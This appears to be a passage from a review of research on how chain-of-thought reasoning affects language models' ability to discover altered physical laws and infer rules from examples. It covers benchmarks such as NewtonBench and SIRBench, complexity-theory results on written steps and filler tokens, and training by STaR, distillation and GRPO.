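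The size of the advantage depended on the difficulty of the law and the setting. On easy laws in the simplest setting, R1 found 88.2% and V3 found 39.6%. On hard laws in that setting, R1 found 36.8% and V3 found 2.1%. On hard laws in the most complex setting, R1 found only 2.8% and V3 found none, while GPT-5 still found 40.3% and GPT-4.1 found 0.7%. The drop in accuracy also varied by subject. Accuracy on the altered laws of heat transfer fell from 68% in an easy setting to 3.3% in the complex one, but for the speed of sound it fell only from 60% to 45%.

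The comparison does not isolate the effect of the trace. GPT-5 may be better at physics than GPT-4.1 for reasons unrelated to its trace. R1 and V3 are a closer match, but as with the science questions, R1's extra training may account for part of its lead. The non-reasoning models also wrote some text as they worked, rather than answering directly. Sharlin and Josephson's experiment was much smaller, but it compared the same model with and without the scratchpad.

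Token counts offer some further evidence. Reasoning models wrote more on harder tasks, while the output of non-reasoning models stayed short at every level. Zheng and colleagues think this ability to write more when needed probably explains the advantage of strong models on complex tasks. Their explanation fits the data, but hard tasks might lengthen traces without the extra text improving answers much. Across models, length was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5-mini wrote less than a third as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored slightly higher.

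All these results come from data without noise. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with random noise added to the data. The lowest noise level, 0.0001, cut symbolic accuracy by 12% to 16%, and higher levels cut it further, but the numerical fit barely changed. Noise therefore mostly affected the model's ability to choose between formulas that fit about equally well. The code tool did not make the model more resistant to noise.

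### What a code tool replaces

If long reasoning traces help mainly by letting a model work through arithmetic, then a tool that does the arithmetic should shrink their advantage. On NewtonBench, a code tool shrank it only partly. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 narrowed from 70 points to 54, mostly because GPT-4.1 improved. The gap between R1 and V3 narrowed from about 35 points to 24, but more than half of that change came from R1 getting worse. A non-reasoning model with the code tool still scored far below a reasoning model without it.

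Zheng and colleagues report that the tool helped models that scored below 40% and slightly hurt those that scored above 40%. All six stronger models lost accuracy, but by very different amounts. The losses for GPT-5 (2.6 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.7) could be chance variation between runs, but those for R1 (6.0) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.7) are hard to attribute to chance.

They suggest that access to code leads strong models to settle on a formula too early. GPT-4.1 ran code largely for basic calculations, while GPT-5-mini more often used it to fit a formula it had already proposed. A good fit may then stop a model from looking for a better formula. To test this idea, they counted words in the traces that suggest exploring, such as "alternatively", and words that suggest checking, such as "verify". When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code once rather than not at all, the share of exploring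 words dropped sharply. In Qwen3-235B, which did better with code, the share stayed about the same.

Zheng and colleagues call this evidence correlational. It also comes from only two models and depends on the assumption that the words in a trace indicate what the model is doing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 45% fewer tokens with the tool, which might explain why its score fell. But R1 wrote slightly more with the tool and its score still fell by six points, so a shorter trace cannot be the whole explanation.

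### Search over many proposals

The Scientific Discovery Evaluation of Song and colleagues includes a formula task with a much longer propose-and-fit loop, which can run for 1,000 rounds. The data come from simulated physical systems, such as oscillators that do not follow a simple spring law. The model writes each proposal as a short Python function with unspecified constants, and an optimiser fits the constants to the data. The program keeps the best functions in several separate pools, so that one early success does not dominate the search, and samples from the pools to write the next prompt.

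A formula passes only if every prediction on the test data is within 10% of the true value. The formula's form doesn't affect the result. The table shows the share of problems passed on data within the training range and outside it. PySR is a widely used conventional program that evolves formulas by mutating and combining them.

| System | Within training range | Outside training range |
|---|---|---|
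| PySR | 13.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5-chat | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.6% | 51.7% |

GPT-5-chat, the non-reasoning model in this comparison, had the same prompts, optimiser and number of rounds as GPT-5 but scored 17 points lower outside the training range. The test probably had 29 problems, because every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 29, although Song and colleagues combined several runs and do not give the number in their description of the task. If there were 29 problems, GPT-5 passed 15 outside the training range and 16 within it, while GPT-5-chat passed 10 outside and 14 within.

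A lead of five problems is suggestive at best. The evidence would be strongest if GPT-5 had passed the same ten problems as GPT-5-chat plus five more. Even then, if each of those five were equally likely to go to either model, all five would go to the same one by chance one time in 16. GPT-5 and R1 also reduced their errors faster than GPT-5-chat during the search and ended with lower errors, which provides some additional support.

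The reasoning model's lead was much smaller here than on NewtonBench, where GPT-5 beat the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 by 70 points. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one would expect a smaller lead if search can partly replace reasoning. With an optimiser and up to 1,000 rounds, a model can make many poor guesses and still find a good formula. On NewtonBench, it had to find the formula largely on its own and submit one answer.

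Replacing PySR with a non-reasoning language model made a bigger difference than adding reasoning. Assuming there were 29 problems, PySR passed one outside the training range, GPT-5-chat passed ten and GPT-5 passed fifteen. Song and colleagues attribute the language models' advantage to their knowledge of which structures are likely, such as damping and periodic forces in an oscillator. But PySR ran with its default settings and may have been at a disadvantage because it favoured shorter formulas. In the one example they print, PySR's formula has four adjustable constants, while each of the four language models' formulas has ten.

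A long formula with ten constants can often fit the data without having the true form, so a good score doesn't show that a model recovered the true equation. Song and colleagues inspected the final formulas and thought that those of R1 and GPT-5 often matched the true equations closely, with few unnecessary terms. The example they print from R1 is less encouraging, since it has nine terms, including one that multiplies the cube of the velocity by a decaying exponential. Some formulas also failed badly outside the training range, where GPT-5's normalised error averaged 266 and GPT-5-chat's averaged 91,118. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 1. A few very large errors can produce such averages even if half the formulas are accurate.

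### Handing the analysis to other software

In 2026, researchers built systems that give more of the scientific work to ordinary programs. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) did this with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two of the non-reasoning models that had done poorly on NewtonBench. The program first varies one input at a time and calculates how strongly each input affects the result. The model then proposes up to five laws, and the program chooses the next measurements, in some versions by finding conditions where the laws' predictions differ most. Finally, the model receives all the measurements and any draft law in a fresh prompt and gives its final answer.

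The program also fits a straight line to the logarithms of the data. For a law such as F = G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log F = log G′ + 2 log m₁ + 2 log m₂ − 1.5 log r

so an ordinary linear fit returns the exponents 2, 2 and −1.5 directly. A reasoning model might do the same analysis in its trace, by doubling r, comparing the two forces and taking the logarithm of their ratio. Here the model receives the result without having to reason about it.

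On medium laws in the simplest setting, the system raised GPT-4.1-mini's symbolic accuracy from 8.3% to 37.5% without a code tool and from 16.7% to 40.3% with one. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 29.2% without the tool and from 37.5% to 43.1% with it. The system also greatly reduced the number of measurements, for example from 43 to about nine per task for GPT-4.1 with the code tool.

These gains came without a reasoning model, but they were uneven. With the code tool, GPT-4.1 improved on only two of the 12 laws and tied on the rest. No version of the system found the altered laws for damped oscillation, polarised light or the Bose–Einstein distribution. None of these is a simple product of powers, so the logarithmic fit could not reveal their form. It would also fail to reveal the hard version of the gravitational law, because the logarithm of (m₁ + m₂)² doesn't split into separate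 terms for the two masses.

Mandve and Fernando cannot tell which part of their system produced the accuracy gains. The system found about as many laws when it chose measurements at random as when it chose them by looking for disagreement. The remaining possible explanations are the initial probes, the logarithmic fit, the small batches of measurements and the fresh final prompt. Mandve and Fernando ran each version only twice per law, and none of the accuracy gains they tested was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

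Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, left the reasoning to the model but organised it with an external system, EpiCompass, which stores the model's hypotheses in a tree. After each experiment, EpiCompass checks every hypothesis against all the results so far and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then assigns a degree of belief to each hypothesis. When the model needs a new hypothesis, it writes four and chooses one. Before submitting a law, it must review the whole tree and either confirm the answer, change it or run more experiments.

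The table shows symbolic accuracy on NewtonBench for three models from 2026. The ordinary agent alternates between reasoning and experiments. Hypothesis Search also writes four candidates each time, but it keeps no tree.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Hypothesis Search | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 49.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 72.1% |

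These models are lighter, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Muse-Glimmer-30B with an ordinary agent did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025, but none of the three reached GPT-5's 75.9%, even with EpiCompass. NewtonBench therefore still distinguishes between models, at least in this class. On hard laws in the most complex setting, the best result in the study was 17.6%.

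Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, removing its parts one after another. Accuracy fell from 60.9% to 57.7% without the belief updates, to 54.6% when they also removed the final review, and to 47.8% when they also removed the step of writing and choosing between several hypotheses. Removing the hypothesis step caused the largest drop, but the order matters, since a part may contribute less once other parts are gone. On a separate test on enzyme reaction speeds, removing the belief updates caused most of the loss, lowering accuracy from 79.0% to 67.9%.

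Yu and colleagues also classified the model's mistakes on NewtonBench. With the ordinary agent, 25.1% of attempts contained claims that the model's own data did not support, and in 15.7% the model noted conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. EpiCompass reduced these shares to 19.8% and 9.5%. By their preliminary count, it used about 10,200 tokens per task, compared with 21,400 for Hypothesis Search, which was less accurate. The content of the model's reasoning and the evidence available to it seem to have mattered more than the length of the trace.

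In NewtonBench, models are told that there is a law to find and which quantities it involves. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent models no task and let each push, throw and drop objects in a simulated room where one physical law was unusual. For example, two balls might rise when they came close together. GPT-6 Astra found the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also stated the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but its experiments never fully supported its reports. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help GPT-6 Astra, which usually stopped after about 40. When Yang and colleagues told it to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

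## Why do written steps help on some tasks and hurt on others?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compute each token by running a fixed number of layers one after another. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent calculations the model can do in sequence before it produces its next token. If the model writes a result down, that result becomes input to the first layer, and the sequence can continue.

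Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5. The row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CABDE, and finally CAEDB. If a model writes out each new row, it needs only the previous row and the next swap at every step, whether there are three swaps or 3,000. To answer directly, it has to work through all the swaps within its layers.

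Some long problems don't need a long chain of written steps. If a coin is turned over 3,000 times, a model can work out which side is up by counting all the turns at once and checking whether the total is odd or even. Complexity theorists generally believe that the cups problem has no such shortcut.

### A theorem about arithmetic

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, made this argument precise for expressions such as (2 + 6) × 4 − 5. To keep the numbers small, they worked modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, the sum 2 + 6 becomes 1, and 4 − 5 becomes 6. A written solution removes one operation at a time:

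(2 + 6) × 4 − 5 = 1 × 4 − 5 = 4 − 5 = 6

Their first theorem concerns direct answering. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then for any prime p, number of layers L and polynomial Q, there is a length n at which no log-precision transformer with L layers and width at most Q(n) can evaluate every expression of up to n symbols modulo p.

TC⁰ is a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, while problems in the class NC¹ may need circuits that get deeper as the input gets longer. A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰, and Feng and colleagues proved that evaluating these expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. Such a transformer therefore can't evaluate them for inputs of every length unless the two classes are the same, which Feng and colleagues say is widely regarded as impossible. "Log-precision" means that the numbers inside the network have few digits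 compared with the length of the input, as they do in real models.

Written steps remove this limit. For every n, there is a five-layer transformer that can write a correct solution to every expression of up to n symbols, and its width does not have to grow with n. Feng and colleagues explain this by the model's "effective depth". The model repeatedly takes its own output as input, so the depth of the whole computation is proportional to the length of the written solution.

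In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps. Their results depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so it cannot track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps |
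| About log n | Little more than with no steps |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| About n² | Tell whether a network of one-way roads connects one town to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These theorems are of little use for predicting how well a particular trained model will do. Training cannot remove the limit on direct answering, but the limit may apply only to inputs far longer than anything a user types. A model also counts as failing if it gets a single expression wrong. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a model may not learn to use its steps effectively, and their constructions use a slightly idealised transformer.

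Experiments with trained models fit the theory fairly well. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and two other tasks. Those that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while those trained on written solutions learned all four tasks. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers needed written steps for three of four arithmetic problems, the three that are inherently serial. But a model can learn the steps without learning a general procedure. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) reports that Feng and colleagues' arithmetic models, trained on expressions with up to 15 numbers, could handle at most 18.

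The theory gives no reason to expect written steps to help when there is no chain of calculations to extend. In *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) found that a transformer needs roughly N parameters in the worst case to memorise N questions and answers, with or without written steps. A phone directory is an example, because no intermediate step leads from a name to a number. This fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that steps added little on questions without calculation.

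Written steps may still help with recall in a different way. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes a proposal that steps work partly by bringing relevant information into the text. Once a model has written down one fact, it may retrieve the next more easily.

### Replacing the steps with dots

If steps help only by giving a model more computation, meaningless text might work just as well. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this by replacing the steps with rows of dots.

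In their main task, 3SUM, the model sees a list of short strings of digits and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. One method is to add up every pair and then look for a third string that brings the total to zero. For example, 10 and 73 give 83, and adding 27 gives 00. Each pair can be added independently, so each dot can handle one pair.

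Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer. On lists of six strings, it learned the task with or without dots. On lists of 12, it scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them, despite five times as many passes through the training data in the version without dots.

The model could use the dots only if half of its training examples showed the sums of pairs written out. When it trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of 14. It also failed in eight of nine runs when the written examples instead used a method in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones.

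Dots let a model do more calculations side by side, but the number of layers still limits its longest chain of calculations. Each dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so feeding it back in cannot carry a result from the top layer above one dot to the bottom layer above the next. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with any polynomial number of dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰, so dots would not help it follow 3,000 swaps of the cups.

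GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler text in earlier tests, but some larger models now benefit from it without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave models a few solved questions that included filler, then added filler before the answer to a new question. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. In one such problem, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79, which is 164.

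Other gains were smaller. DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, but only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall and add two facts. Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, improved slightly on a task about letters and did not improve on addition.

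Brauer and colleagues also looked at where the intermediate values of the equations appeared inside DeepSeek V3. When the model answered directly, the values appeared one after another in successive layers. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but spread out over the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. One would expect this if dots spread out a single pass through the layers, while written steps let the model start each new pass with an earlier result.

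The content of the steps matters when a chain of calculations is too long for the model's layers to complete in one pass. For shorter chains and for calculations that can run in parallel, extra text can help regardless of what it contains. A higher score with written steps therefore doesn't show on its own that the model used their content.

### Finding a pattern from examples

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that writing steps lowered accuracy when models had to infer a pattern, even though a model that ignored its own steps should do no worse than one that wrote none. Each question gave a few examples of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input. Across the nine datasets, the inputs were grids of symbols to transform, lists of numbers, or sentences to translate into an artificial language.

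Zheng and colleagues tested 16 non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 8,594 questions. Direct answering beat step-by-step reasoning by 5.1 points on average (about 30% against 25%). More elaborate methods did even worse. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and actions, trailed direct answering by 8.0 points, and Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, trailed it by 9.6. Small models tended to lose the most from writing steps, while the largest sometimes did about as well with steps as without.

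The losses were greatest on symbolic tasks, the category in which Sprague and colleagues had found the largest gains. The two results are compatible because sorting words or tracking coin flips requires applying a known rule, while these datasets require the model to find the rule first.

Written steps may hurt because they push the examples in the prompt further away from the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. They also moved the models' real reasoning in front of the examples, so that the answer came straight after the examples. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of direct answering. On two datasets, the recitations did less harm than real reasoning, even when they were longer. Distance therefore explains part of the loss,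 but something in the reasoning itself must also do harm.

On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could check the stated rules, models were worse at finding a correct rule than at applying one. On one of these, MiniSCAN, models found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, but 16.7% of their step-by-step answers were right, so many correct answers must have followed an incorrect rule.

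Zheng and colleagues explain this by two processes that run together. In explicit reasoning, the model states a rule and applies it. In implicit reasoning, it picks up the pattern without stating it, as it does when it answers directly. On their account, step-by-step prompting adds poor explicit reasoning and weakens implicit reasoning by moving the examples further from the answer. On the number lists, correct step-by-step answers were 7.5 times as likely to come with a wrong stated rule and a correct direct answer as with a correct rule and a wrong direct answer. On MiniSCAN, the ratio was 3.6.

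This is better evidence that the stated rules were often wrong than that an implicit process corrected the answers. The researchers inferred that process from separate runs and did not observe it in the step-by-step runs. A wrong rule can also give the right output by luck. For example, if the true rule is to double a number, a model that applies the rule "add 2" will still turn 2 into 4.

Reasoning models did not clearly do better. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, o1-mini 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% when it answered directly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with 28.4%. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as much.

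### Games with hidden rules

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rules of a game after reading a record of play. Each game was a version of chess, poker, blackjack or a dice game, with a mix of ordinary and invented rules. An invented rule might let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether the model's description matched the true rule.

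Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one invented chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues found similar gaps in the other games.

Some of the gap may come from model size. QwQ and the tested version of DeepSeek-R1 each have 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The other two reasoning models were Grok-3-Mini and OpenAI's o3. But o3 is not a small model, and it also did worse on the invented rules.

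The researchers read the failed traces of three reasoning models and sorted the errors by type. The most common was using arithmetic where it didn't belong, such as treating the suits of cards as numbers. This accounted for 40% to 61% of errors, depending on the model and game. Models also generalised from too few examples and made up rules that the record of play did not support. Errors in how the model split up the problem or when it stopped were much rarer.

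Jin and colleagues then tried to fix these errors without further training. They gave the models a template with instructions to identify the pieces or cards, propose rules and check the rules against new cases. They also provided worked examples without arithmetic and limited each answer to 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on the first three invented rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%. In most games, the reasoning models then did better than the non-reasoning ones. This suggests that errors in the reasoning, rather than reasoning itself, had caused the problem, although the non-reasoning models did not get the same help.

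### Rules in biology and chemistry

*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIRBench-V1, a set of seven tasks in which the rules are not equations. In one task, the model is given stretches of DNA and the proteins they code for, and has to reconstruct the table that matches each group of three DNA letters with an amino acid. Models learn the real table in training, so Lin and colleagues replaced it with a random one. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 82% with the real table and 13% with the random one.

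They compared four ways of answering. In the first, the model gave only the answer. In the second, it stated a rule and then applied it. In the third, it proposed five rules and took a vote among the resulting answers. In the fourth, it tested five rules on the examples, improved the best one and repeated this up to three times. The table shows the average score over the seven tasks.

| Model | Answer only | State a rule first | Vote among five rules | Test and improve rules |
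|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 39.1 |

Stating a rule first lowered the average for all three models, as *The Curse of CoT* would predict. The size of the loss is uncertain because most of the chemistry tasks had only 30 questions, and one of them, predicting the product of a reaction, accounts for nearly two-thirds of Haiku's loss and over half of Gemini's. Gemini also kept its built-in thinking on throughout, so its results show the effect of having to state a rule in the answer, not the effect of reasoning.

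Testing the rules made up for all the accuracy that Haiku and GPT-4.1 lost by stating a rule, but it barely helped Gemini. In one task, the model had to work out how a DNA sequence had changed, for example by being reversed, and a program could run the proposed rules on the examples. GPT-4.1 scored 31.4% on this task when it gave only the answer, 28.7% when it stated a rule, and 35.6% when it tested its rules.

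Lin and colleagues also ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered its average score from 20.0 to 17.0. It raised scores on all four chemistry tasks but lowered them on all three biology tasks, including from 27.2% to 3.2% on the changed DNA sequences. On the biology tasks, the model often wrote more than 32,000 tokens without finishing. Much of the loss probably came from failing to reach an answer rather than reasoning to a wrong one.

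### How errors add up

Long reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If an answer needs 20 steps and each has a 0.95 chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a model had a 5% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of getting through 200 steps without one would be about one in 28,500. This assumes that mistakes are independent, that every step matters and that the model never corrects itself. If it caught and fixed four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step would fall to 1%, and the chance of getting through 20 steps would rise to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

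Jin and colleagues use a model in which each step can also reduce earlier error. They treat the answer as a point in space and write e for the distance and direction from the true answer to the model's current belief. After step k,

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε

where γ is how far the model moves at each step, α is how well the step addresses the problem and ε is random error. (They let γ and α vary from step to step.) If γ is 0.5 and α is 1, each step halves the existing error and adds some noise. If α is negative, the step is misleading and the error grows.

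They conclude that there is always a best length, beyond which more reasoning makes the answer worse, but this doesn't follow from the equation. If γ and α stay the same and the noise is equally large at every step, the expected squared error either keeps falling towards a fixed level or keeps rising. For the error to fall first and rise later, the steps would have to get worse as the trace goes on. That may happen in practice, but it is an additional assumption.

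### Why altered laws of physics are different

These losses seem to conflict with NewtonBench's results, where reasoning models did much better than non-reasoning ones at finding altered laws of physics. Finding a law also means inferring a rule from examples.

The explanation must lie mainly in the tasks. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because some of the same models took both kinds of test. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than DeepSeek-V3 on NewtonBench but tied with it in *The Curse of CoT*. QwQ-32B had the lowest score of the seven models that Zheng and colleagues compared on three datasets, yet it found over three times as many altered laws as any non-reasoning model.

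One difference between the tasks is what the model has to submit. In *The Curse of CoT*, it only needs the output for one new input, which it can sometimes get by picking up the pattern without knowing the rule. On NewtonBench, it has to write down the law, so direct answering loses this advantage. On SIRBench-V1, it has to submit the random DNA table, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model of the three, scored 32% against 13% for GPT-4.1. But the games also required models to state the rules, and reasoning models still did worse.

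The kind of rule also matters. Finding an exponent takes a chain of calculations, and written steps can make that chain longer. But the habit of calculating hurts when the rule is about chess pieces or card suits. The kind of rule can't be the whole explanation either, because step-by-step prompting also did worse on lists of numbers.

NewtonBench lets the model choose its own measurements, while the other tests provide a fixed set of examples. If two rules fit the examples, a model that can experiment can look for a case where the rules give different results. But reasoning models also had a small lead in the formula search of Song and colleagues, where the data were fixed, and the system built by Mandve and Fernando found about as many laws when it measured at random as when it chose its measurements. Choosing the measurements is probably useful, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

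Checking against data is the factor with the best support. A proposed law predicts a number for every measurement, so a wrong law usually produces a clear error and the model can try again. Mistakes then don't add up as they do in the 20-step calculation, because a bad guess wastes time but need not affect the final answer. Models can also check rules about DNA or chess pieces, but they often don't unless told to. Testing rules on the examples improved results for all three models on SIRBench-V1, and the template that helped in the games included a check. No experiment has isolated this factor, though, since Jin and colleagues combined the check with other instructions and Lin and colleagues also let the models propose more rules.

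The models that lost accuracy from reasoning in these three studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check their work more reliably. In 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon scored much higher on mathematical and algorithmic tasks at higher effort, which suggests that newer models make far fewer mistakes in carrying out a procedure when they reason for longer. But those tasks included following a stated rule, which the models in *The Curse of CoT* were already better at than finding a rule, so the tests don't show how much newer models have improved at finding one.

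## How does eliciting reasoning compare with training on reasoning traces?

A fair comparison would test five versions of one base model on the same problems. For recovering formulas from data, one version would answer directly and another would be prompted to write out its steps. The other three would be trained, one on datasets paired with their formulas, one on the same datasets with a derivation before each formula, and one by reinforcement learning.

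The comparison needs a version of the model trained on formulas alone. A model trained on derivations may beat a prompted model only because it has practised the task. A model trained on the same formulas without derivations has had the same practice, so if the model trained on derivations still does better, the gain must come from the derivations or from the extra text they let the model write.

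Published work on formula recovery covers only some of these versions. An early study of commonsense and arithmetic questions came closer to comparing them all.

### Training on a model's own solutions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on reasoning traces that it had written itself. Their method works like this:

1. A prompt with a few worked examples gets the model to write a trace and an answer for each training question.
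2. The researchers keep the traces that led to the right answer.
3. If the model got a question wrong, a new prompt reveals the right answer, and the model writes steps that lead to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all these traces, leaving out the revealed answers.
5. The improved model writes new traces, and the process repeats.

The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

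| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Elicited steps | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned on its own traces | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Training on answers alone helped more than eliciting reasoning steps, and training on reasoning traces helped most. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so the untrained model was close to guessing when it answered directly. These results probably understate what elicitation can do, because at the time elicitation helped only much larger models.

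The traces from step 3 are post-hoc rationalisations, since the model had seen the answer before it wrote them. Including them in training still raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. A trace can therefore be useful for training even if it does not show how the model would have found the answer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists STaR among the forerunners of today's reasoning models. Like them, STaR generates attempts, checks them against an outside signal and makes successful reasoning more likely.

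### Distillation and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek began its work on R1 by training a model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no example traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its traces grew longer during training, although the scoring rule did not reward length. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

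To train R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable traces and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 traces with correct answers. It then fine-tuned the base model again on these traces and about 200,000 other examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Because R1's training combined fine-tuning on traces with reinforcement learning, we cannot tell from its scores how much either contributed.

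DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models from other developers on the same 800,000 or so examples. Training a model to reproduce a stronger model's output is called distillation. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after distillation, but only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. Distillation can show a model solutions that it would almost never have found through reinforcement learning, which can only reward what the model already writes at least occasionally.

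Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested how much the length of the training examples matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples, which were either long traces from DeepSeek-R1 or short worked solutions. The short solutions also contained steps, so the test compared long reasoning with short reasoning. The model trained on long traces scored 86.7% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 33.3% on AIME 2024, while the model trained on short solutions scored 53.1% and 2.3%. Their answers on MATH500 averaged about 4,300 and 430 tokens, respectively.

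Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own chat version, scored 59.9% and 6.7% on the same tests without any of this training. It did better than the model trained on short solutions, but its developer had already trained it extensively. Models used as "prompted" baselines have usually been trained on some reasoning traces already.

Training on traces also makes direct answering harder to measure. A third model, trained on a mixture of long traces and short solutions, scored 77.4% on MATH500 with thinking off, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on short solutions. But it wrote almost 3,000 tokens per answer, so it was still reasoning at length. A fair comparison should therefore take the direct-answering score from the model before any training on traces.

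### How reinforcement learning scores a group of attempts

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and most of the formula studies below use it too. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares their scores with each other. The advantage of an attempt is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

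where Rᵢ is the attempt's own score. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps one lucky group from altering the model too much.

Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-Scientist*, use a score that suits formula recovery. A formula whose predictions are off by 100% or more on average scores zero. Each tenfold reduction in error adds a third of a point, up to a full point at 0.1%. Suppose the model proposes four formulas for the same data:

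| Formula | Average error | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100% | 0 | −1.41 |
| Square root | 10% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Logarithm | 10% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Ratio | 1% | 0.67 | +1.41 |

The mean score is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.236, so the ratio's advantage is (0.67 − 0.33)/0.236 ≈ 1.41. The model becomes more likely to propose a ratio for such data, even though this one was not accurate enough for a full point.

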